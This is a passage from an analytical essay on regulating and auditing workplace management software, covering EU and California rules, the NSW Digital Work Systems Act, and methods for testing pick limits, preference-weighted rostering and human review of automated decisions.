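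Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for writing the EU Platform Work Directive into national law, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. The German government had not published a draft by late September, when the upper house asked it for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

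About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most of these people can't yet rely on the new rules in a dispute with a platform. They can still use data protection law, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

None of this covers the depot's pickers, who are ordinary employees. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend similar protection to them. Aloisi and De Stefano report that the Commission had not adopted its proposal as of 30 November 2026, but that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would do so in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to include a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. A duty to suspend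 would matter more to the pickers than a right to appeal, because most of what the pacing software does to them is never a decision that anyone could appeal.

### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the result, and may not use the result if the human can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then gets a written notice and may ask for a description of her data.

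The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. If software reports that a worker was idle for 34 minutes, the reviewer can confirm it from a 34-minute gap in the scan log without learning that the conveyor had jammed. In June the bill still required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and expressly covered independent contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final text has neither provision, so gig workers will probably benefit only if the law counts them as employees.

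| Part of the rule | EU Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss or restriction of an account, refused pay and similar decisions | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software |
| Recipient | Trained people with authority | "A human", with no stated qualifications |
| Information | Written reasons, plus the system's main parameters and their importance | The system's own data or other evidence |
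| Power | May override the system, with protection from dismissal | Can block the use of a result |
| Deadline | Two weeks to answer a request | None |
| While waiting | Human decides first, but the decision can stand during a later review | Human checks before the employer acts |

SB 947 has the better default, because the check comes before the punishment. Once an employer is shown to have used an automated system, the act also puts the burden on the employer to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the act doesn't define "primarily", and an employer could try to avoid the duty by having a manager write her own paragraph about each worker.

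The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Breaches of the European rules on human decisions and review can bring fines up to the maximum under data protection law, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Employers' objections

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, arguing that compliance would raise costs for employers and consumers, that any misstep could expose even the smallest firms to expensive litigation, and that the bill would discourage tools that might reduce bias. The governor had vetoed a broader version in 2025, partly because it required notices for "even the most innocuous tools".

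The cost of the reviews looks small. If a warehouse has 1,400 workers and software picks out the slowest 5% each week, as with Amazon's automatic write-ups, there would be 70 cases to review. At 15 minutes each and $40 an hour, the reviews would cost $700 a week, or 50 cents per worker. An employer that finds this too expensive could lower the cost by disciplining fewer people.

The worry about litigation is more reasonable, though the final law reduces the risk. Employees can't sue under the act, and the notice requirement applies only after a disciplinary decision, so a firm that only uses software to draft its rosters doesn't have to give notice. A small shop with no legal department still has to work out whether its scheduling tool counts as an automated decision system and what "primarily" means.

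Waiting for a human decision can also do harm. While a platform investigates suspected fraud, the driver may go on charging for false trips, and a roster that needs approval by five o'clock is useless at seven. When money is at stake, a platform can usually wait and recover the loss later. For rosters, it helps to agree on a fallback in advance, such as reissuing last week's roster. The firm should also let managers raise the rule behind a case, so that a manager who has approved the same kind of exception ten times can have it written into the software.

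### Who should receive the case

Hard cases usually go to line managers. They can act within minutes, and a good one knows when a picker has been limping. But they often have the same target as the software, and some of the call-centre workers Dencik and colleagues interviewed worried more about a hostile manager than about the software. It makes sense to send a late shift or a missed break to line managers first, because speed matters and the stakes are low, but they shouldn't make the final decision on dismissals from their own teams.

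The system should pass any decision that could injure someone to a safety officer, who knows more about shoulder injuries than a shift manager does and doesn't usually earn a bonus for how many items workers pick. The officer also needs the authority to slow the line. Amazon's Soteria team had the expertise and the data but could only make recommendations, and leadership rejected its recommendations.

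A worker representative is more independent of the employer, and may be the only person who sees that 30 separate complaints have the same cause. Representatives need technical help to do this well, as the German works councils in the INCODING project found. The Platform Work Directive lets representatives call in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. A picker may not want her representative to see her medical details, so she should be able to choose whether the representative gets the file.

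In many cases, the worker is the best person to ask. When a picker mentions a sore wrist, messaging her to ask whether she wants lighter goods or Saturday off costs a few cents, so by the escalation rule it is worth doing even if it rarely changes anything. Asking would also have prevented the mistake of taking away a shift she needed. But her answer isn't enough to decide whether a dangerous shift is acceptable, because she may agree to it for fear of getting fewer hours. If the software proposes a seventh night in a row and she says yes, it should still send the case to the safety officer. And if 40 pickers ask for a slower pace in the same month, it should send the issue to whoever can change the target and to the pickers' representatives, because reviewing the requests separately would only produce 40 exceptions.

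## How each approach could be audited

A depot could cap its pickers' workload, model their preferences and have a manager review every dismissal without changing how it treats them. The cap might be too high to matter, the system might give their preferences almost no weight, and the manager might be too busy to read the files. To detect this, an auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, records the employer can't easily alter, and a test that a safeguard with no effect would fail.

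### Testing a hard limit

Suppose the depot claims that no picker handles more than 2,000 items in a shift. An empty violation log, the obvious record to ask for, is weak evidence of this because the software that enforces the limit usually writes the log too, and one fault can affect both. Amazon's Elderwand tool, which could not enforce its limit because of how it sampled picks, might have miscounted violations for the same reason.

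The auditor needs a count of picks from a source other than the log. Suppose 40 pickers worked on Friday night and the log shows an average of 1,900 picks each, or 76,000 in all, but the delivery records show that 84,000 items left the building. The difference of 8,000 is 200 per picker, which would put the true average at 2,100. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a machine that picks some of the goods, but the depot should have to provide that explanation. The auditor can check working hours in a similar way against payroll and door records.

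Averages also hide the worst cases, so the auditor should look at each worker's busiest hour, shift and week, and at results just below the limit. If 300 shifts end at between 1,990 and 2,000 picks and none goes higher, either the software stopped assigning items or someone recorded the extra picks under another login. Scan times can usually show which happened. When the cap works, a picker's scans stop or she switches to other work, but if extra picks were recorded under another login, one login may show scans in two distant aisles within seconds.

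The auditor then has to look for harm in work that the limit doesn't cover, such as packing, agency shifts or the manager's own late nights. An audit of driving hours alone would have missed the rise in unsafe driving after the American logging-device mandate. The auditor should list the kinds of work to check before seeing the data. Otherwise, with enough of them to compare, the auditor will find one that got worse by chance.

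Employers can also pass an audit by changing definitions. If the depot starts counting a carton of six bottles as one pick, the pick count falls but the load stays the same, so the auditor should compare total weight as well. Managers may switch the limit off on difficult days, so the auditor also needs a record of every override. The auditor can easily test the planning software in advance by simulating a night when three of the eight pickers are ill and checking whether the software delays orders or exceeds the limit.

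### Testing a preference model

An employer that uses learned preferences claims that its model predicts what workers want and that its rosters take those preferences into account. It could prove the first claim and let people assume the second.

To test prediction, the auditor holds back some of the workers' answers when fitting their individual models. If each of the depot's 200 pickers answers 28 comparisons and the auditor holds back six from each, the test set has 1,200 answers. An accuracy of 56% would then have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is enough to show that the models predict better than chance, though six answers are too few to tell much about any one picker. The auditor should also fit a single model to everyone's answers. If it predicts equally well, the individual models don't improve prediction.

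A firm can raise the accuracy figure by asking easy questions, such as whether people prefer the same hours and pay with or without a night shift, so the auditor should choose the pairs of options. The average can also be good even when one group is served badly. If accuracy at the depot is 65% for 160 permanent staff and 40% for 40 agency staff, the overall figure is 60%, but the figure for agency staff is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

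Held-out answers test only whether the model predicts choices between imagined schedules. A month later, the auditor can ask workers how rested they feel and which of their last two rosters they would rather repeat, then check whether the model gave the better rosters higher scores. These answers should go to the auditor, not the employer, because a picker who is worried about her hours may say that everything is fine. Requests to swap shifts are an easier check. If the model works, the people with the highest-scoring rosters should not be the ones requesting the most swaps.

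To test whether workers' preferences affect the rosters, an auditor can set λ, the weight on those preferences, to zero and rerun last month's rosters with everything else unchanged. If staffing costs fall from €400,000 to €399,950 and three people out of 200 get different shifts, the depot was spending €50 a month on its workers' preferences, however sophisticated the model. If costs fall by €6,000 and 120 people's shifts change, the weight has a real effect on the rosters.

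Some optimisers choose at random between equally good rosters, so the auditor should run each setting several times. She should also confirm that her copy of the software reproduces the rosters the depot issued, in case the firm gave her a more generous version. She should choose the weeks to audit herself, because a firm that knows the date of the audit can raise λ for a month.

An auditor can also rerun the software to find out whether a firm uses workers' preferences to hold down pay. The auditor swaps the preference scores of randomly chosen workers and recalculates their pay offers. If the offers change, the pay system is using the scores, even if the firm has promised not to.

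### Testing human review

Escalation depends on reviewers catching decisions that would wrongly harm someone. The previous section called the chance that they do so r. An auditor can measure r by slipping seeded files, each containing a known mistake, into the reviewers' queue. One file might propose dismissing a picker for being slow when the repair history shows that the picker's scanner had a failing battery. The auditor should also seed some files with sound decisions, to catch a reviewer who overturns everything. No seeded file should concern anyone currently employed.

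If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted mistakes, r is about 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. If they catch none, the true rate could be as high as 7%. In the earlier example, a review was worthwhile once reviewers corrected 2.5% of harmful decisions. To show that reviewers fall below that rate, an auditor would need them to miss all of about 120 planted mistakes. Reviewers may learn to recognise invented workers, who tend to have no holidays or old complaints on file, so it is better to adapt real past cases.

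The override rate is easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because reviewers who overturn 1% of decisions may be supervising excellent software or approving almost everything without scrutiny. A second reviewer with full information can check a random sample. If she finds ten mistakes in 100 decisions and the original reviewers corrected only one, the rate is low because they are missing mistakes. Auditors can also compare reviewers who receive cases at random. If one overturns 1% and another 12%, at least one of them is applying the wrong standard.

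An auditor can use time per case to rule out a proper review but not to confirm one, since a reviewer may leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it. The auditor learns more by checking whether the reviewer opened the repair history or contacted the worker, and whether the same written reasons appear word for word in 50 cases.

All these tests cover only cases that reached a reviewer. A firm can improve all its figures by raising the threshold for escalation, so the auditor also has to follow people the software never flagged. In the earlier firm of 10,000 workers, the software flagged 200 on a typical day, of whom four faced serious harm. Suppose the auditor looks closely at 300 of the other 9,800 and finds three whom an automated decision had seriously harmed, for instance by cutting their shifts until they quit. That would suggest about 98 such people among the 9,800. Because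 the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 280, but even 20 is five times the four in the review queue who faced serious harm.

### Why injury counts are a weak test

Checking only whether fewer people get hurt can miss a large improvement, because injuries are rare enough for chance to hide it. A group that averages 100 injuries a year will often have 90 or 110 by chance.

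Suppose an auditor compares two equal groups of workers, one with a cap on picks and one without. If injuries occur independently, the total number she needs to observe across both groups is roughly

injuries needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ((2 − f) / f)²

f is the fraction by which the cap reduces the injury rate. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction. Elderwand's team expected its cap to reduce risk by about 19%, while the slope in the same study implied 3% to 4%. The table assumes five injuries per 100 workers a year without the cap.

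| True fall in the injury rate | Injuries needed | Worker-years needed | Time for a depot with 200 pickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | about 710 | about 15,700 | 79 years |
| 4% | about 18,800 | about 384,000 | 1,900 years |

Very large employers can detect smaller changes in injury rates, but even they may have too little data. Project Soteria's data covered about 423,000 Amazon employees over 28 weeks, which is at most 228,000 worker-years. At Amazon's 2020 injury rate, that would mean about 15,000 injuries, too few to detect a 4% fall reliably. Differences between sites would further increase the number needed.

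When an employer reports no significant change in injuries, the auditor should ask how large a change it could have detected. The Core AI review, for example, could not rule out either a benefit or a harm from slower picking. Injury counts are also easy to distort. If supervisors discourage reporting and one injury in five goes unrecorded, the rate appears to fall by 20%, slightly more than Elderwand's team hoped to achieve with the cap.

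With exposure measures, such as picks per shift, an auditor would need far less than 79 years of data. Suppose picks average 2,398 a shift and typically vary by about 300 between shifts. If the shifts were independent, she could detect a fall to 1,940 with the same statistical confidence after only seven shifts in each group. In practice she would want several weeks of data from many workers, to be sure that the shifts were typical.

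A drop in exposure, measured as fewer picks, proves that the work changed, but showing that the change protects shoulders takes other evidence. Pain surveys fall somewhere between measuring exposure and measuring injuries. If 30% of pickers report back or shoulder pain in a given month, detecting a 19% fall would take answers from about 1,900 pickers, and the result would depend on their answering frankly.

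It would make sense for local auditors to check exposure at every workplace and for a regulator to study injuries across many employers. The regulator could pool records from hundreds of depots to learn how injury risk rises with the number of picks, and the auditors could then check that number at each depot. Employers should still report every injury, because a sudden cluster may reveal a hazard that nobody thought to measure.

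### The New South Wales Act

Most of these tests need records that only the employer holds. In February 2026 New South Wales passed the Digital Work Systems Act, which covers who may inspect management software. The act amends the state's general work-safety law and received assent on 18 February, according to Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws*. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which includes both language models and simple rules that send warnings to slow workers.

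NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) sets out duties of different strengths. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of these systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The same standard applies specifically to the way a system allocates work. The business must also *consider* whether that allocation creates a risk of:

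- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

The law sets no maximum for any of these. A depot that examined its target of 350 picks an hour and recorded its reasons might satisfy the duty to consider but still breach the duty to ensure safety if working at that rate injured people. An auditor would have to test compliance with both duties, since a risk assessment on file is little evidence of how fast people are made to work.

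Much depends on "reasonably practicable", a standard already in the state's safety law. SafeWork NSW, the regulator, lists the factors to weigh: how likely the harm is, how serious it could be, what the business knows or ought to know about it, the ways to reduce it, and, last, whether the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a slower pace would cost the depot €300,000 a year and prevent €240,000 worth of injuries. The change would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the depot might still have to make it, because a cost one quarter higher than the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

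Because the wording refers to knowledge, a company whose own safety team has linked discipline to injuries would struggle to claim ignorance. That could tempt firms not to commission such studies, although the words "ought reasonably to know" limit what they would gain by avoiding the research.

According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the duty also extends beyond employees to workers whose activities the business influences or directs. This seems broad enough to include many self-employed couriers, whom the health rules in the EU's Platform Work Directive do not cover.

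SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out that union officials with a safety entry permit can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach. The new power lets them require "reasonable assistance" with the inspection. Officials can look at a conveyor unaided, but to find how much weight a system gives rest breaks, they need a password and someone to explain the database. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow the regulator's guidelines. According to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a company that refuses can face a fine of up to A$66,770, but it need not give assistance that would break another law.

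Almost none of this is in force yet. SafeWork NSW says that only the provisions for writing the guidelines have started. It plans two rounds of talks with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation. The inspection power can't begin until at least a month after the guidelines are published. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election. A national review of safety law may also lead to revisions. In October 2026, Australia's main union federation, the ACTU, reported in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* that the review recommends a national AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation and work intensity. If national model laws eventually cover the same matters, the state must review its own laws.

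Business groups object mainly to union access. Before the bill passed, Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) warned that it would open up basic scheduling software and company emails, and asked the state government to let only its own inspectors examine digital systems. The lower house had already removed the word "software" from the definition because of concerns that it would cover email. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the example of a building firm that runs everything through one portal. A union official checking rosters might also see the firm's profit margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, which is presumably when a stoppage would hurt most.

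This concern is fair, but the firm could address it by showing the official only the relevant tables, or by exporting them, so it is a weak reason to refuse access altogether. Relying on inspectors alone would be simpler if there were enough of them, but Business NSW itself counts 51 new inspectors in a state where it expects the law to affect hundreds of thousands of businesses. In The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation*, supporters of the law reply that the power is tied to safety concerns and does not give unions unrestricted access to a company's technology.

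Safety specialists have a different complaint. The chair of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, quoted in the Mondaq article *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article The Legal Implications*, said that fatigue and psychological injury remain the same risks whether a human or a machine assigns the task. That is true, and many lawyers think the old duty already covered software. But inspectors can interview a human manager they suspect, whereas they need an optimiser's settings and logs to investigate it. The case for a special rule is therefore stronger for inspection than for the duty itself.

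The law has a gap in auditing that business groups haven't complained about. A union official must suspect a breach before she can use the power to "access and inspect", and slow damage may give nobody grounds for suspicion until someone has analysed the records. It is also unclear whether the power includes making the employer rerun its rosters with the welfare weight at zero. If it covers only looking at the screen, an official could confirm that the weight exists but not whether it changes the rosters. The guidelines could say that reasonable assistance includes running this test.

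### Audits by workers

Workers have sometimes run audits without the employer's help. In 2020 the American grocery-delivery company Shipt replaced its pay formula, $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, with one it did not publish. The company said the new formula would better reflect the effort each order took, but many workers thought it was cutting their pay.

In *Bargaining With The Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe a tool they built with worker organisers to calculate what each order would have earned under the old pay formula. Workers sent screenshots of their pay history to a phone number, and software read the figures. For example, one $187.55 order paid $14.00 before tips, but would have paid $19.07 under the old formula. The final analysis used 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

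Average pay had risen by 57 cents an order. But about 41% or 42% of the workers were earning less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those had lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, so good weeks were not making up for bad ones. Shipt had said that average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some markets, according to Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. The tool's results are compatible with that statement even though many workers lost pay, so an auditor should check more than the average.

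Calacci and Pentland could not find out why some workers lost pay. The only other thing they knew about the workers was where they worked, which didn't explain the losses. Organisers recruited the participants during a campaign about pay, so workers with a grievance were probably more likely to send screenshots, and the 41% may be too high for Shipt as a whole. The comparison also takes the orders as given, so the tool would not detect whether the new system changed how many orders someone received.

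Hourly pay was even harder to calculate. The researchers counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, including breaks and any work for other apps. By this rough measure, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. *Gig2Gether* (2025), which presents a tool for sharing data across several kinds of gig work, points out that pay figures alone show only part of what workers struggle with. For example, a screenshot of earnings doesn't record a near miss at a junction.

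A later project had more influence on the law. For *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Rao and colleagues worked with a Colorado drivers' union to measure how much of each fare ride-hailing platforms keep. They collected more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers said the figures helped shape and pass a 2024 state transparency law. A bill had failed the year before, and some organisers blamed platform lobbyists, who could cite internal data when the union had only anecdotes.

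The project covered many trips but only 45 drivers, and another thousand trips from the same people would reveal little about other drivers. Drivers had first complained about misleading bonus offers, but the project measured the share of each fare because it was easier to collect. An offer stays on the screen for only 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is on the road, so recording offers would have been laborious and dangerous.

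European and British drivers can instead ask a platform for their own data, and the Uber earnings study by Binns and colleagues relied on requests that Worker Info Exchange made on drivers' behalf. But Calacci and colleagues report that platforms hampered the organisation's efforts by failing to comply, and that drivers had little legal recourse. Even a full reply contains only the driver's own records. It leaves out her colleagues' pay, which she needs for comparison, and may not include the software's objective.

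Access to a platform's records matters most when a worker has lost the job. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that helps organisers estimate the wages drivers lose when a platform deactivates them, and notes that contesting the decision requires information that platforms obscure. A driver can prove her past earnings from her own records, but she needs the platform's records to prove that the fraud score was wrong.

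### Independence, trade secrets and privacy

The employer has the best data but also the strongest reason to want the system to pass. When Core AI checked Soteria, one Amazon team was reviewing another. An outside firm isn't necessarily more independent if the employer chooses it, pays it, decides what it may examine and can keep the report private. Unions have the opposite incentive, since a damaging finding may help them in the next pay talks. Academics depend on companies for access and may hesitate to risk losing it.

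No auditor is free of interests, so it helps to divide the work. The employer could pay into a fund, and the regulator or the workers' representatives could choose the auditor. The auditor would publish her tests before she sees any data, and would publish her results whatever they are. The representatives could then suggest where to look, but not decide what she finds.

*TAKE THE MIC* (2025), a report on workers' influence over technology by the American advocacy group TechEquity, warns of "participation washing", in which an employer consults workers for show. Its conditions for avoiding this include technical training, protection from reprisals and legal requirements with real enforcement. Workers also need paid time to do the checking, because a picker can't check a roster model in her lunch break.

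Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than employers often suggest. An auditor can test a rostering program on the firm's own computers and take away only the results, such as the number of shifts that changed when λ was set to zero, so the code can stay private. Some employers already disclose more than this. TechEquity describes an agreement between Spanish unions and a food-delivery platform that entitles the unions to know who developed the system, what data trained it and what its impact assessments found. The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to disclose their systems' main parameters.

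But a description of a system can't replace testing it. A firm could truthfully list "worker wellbeing" among its parameters and still give it a weight too small to affect most decisions, such as a hundredth of a cent.

Workers' privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful records are often the most personal. Some people in the Shipt study had no other source of income, so their pay data revealed nearly everything they earned. The tool gave workers average pay for their area only if at least ten others there had signed up. An auditor at the depot could follow a similar rule when reporting results by group. Even so, colleagues might recognise one of the 20 pickers with old shoulder injuries from a figure for a single shift. For those pickers, the auditor could report whether the depot met the standard and keep the numbers confidential.

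Scan logs also tempt the employer to discipline workers, because the records a depot keeps to prove it respects breaks can show who takes the longest ones. Where possible, the auditor should work from data the depot already collects, replace names with codes, and delete her copy once any appeal period ends. The contract should forbid managers from using audit data for discipline.

A small employer can't afford every test in this section. The table lists which test to run first for each remedy and what even a careful audit is likely to miss.

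| Remedy | Claim to test | Evidence | Cheapest useful test | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Nobody exceeds the limit | Scan logs, delivery records, payroll hours, overrides | Compare logged picks with items shipped on the busiest shifts | Strain from work the limit doesn't count |
| Learned preferences | Rosters reflect what workers want | Held-out choices, later wellbeing reports, past rosters | Rerun last month's rosters with the welfare weight at zero | Wishes that workers have given up or that nobody asked about |
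| Escalation | Reviewers correct harmful decisions | Seeded cases, review logs, follow-up of unflagged workers | Plant 40 known mistakes in the queue | Gradual harm that never becomes a case |
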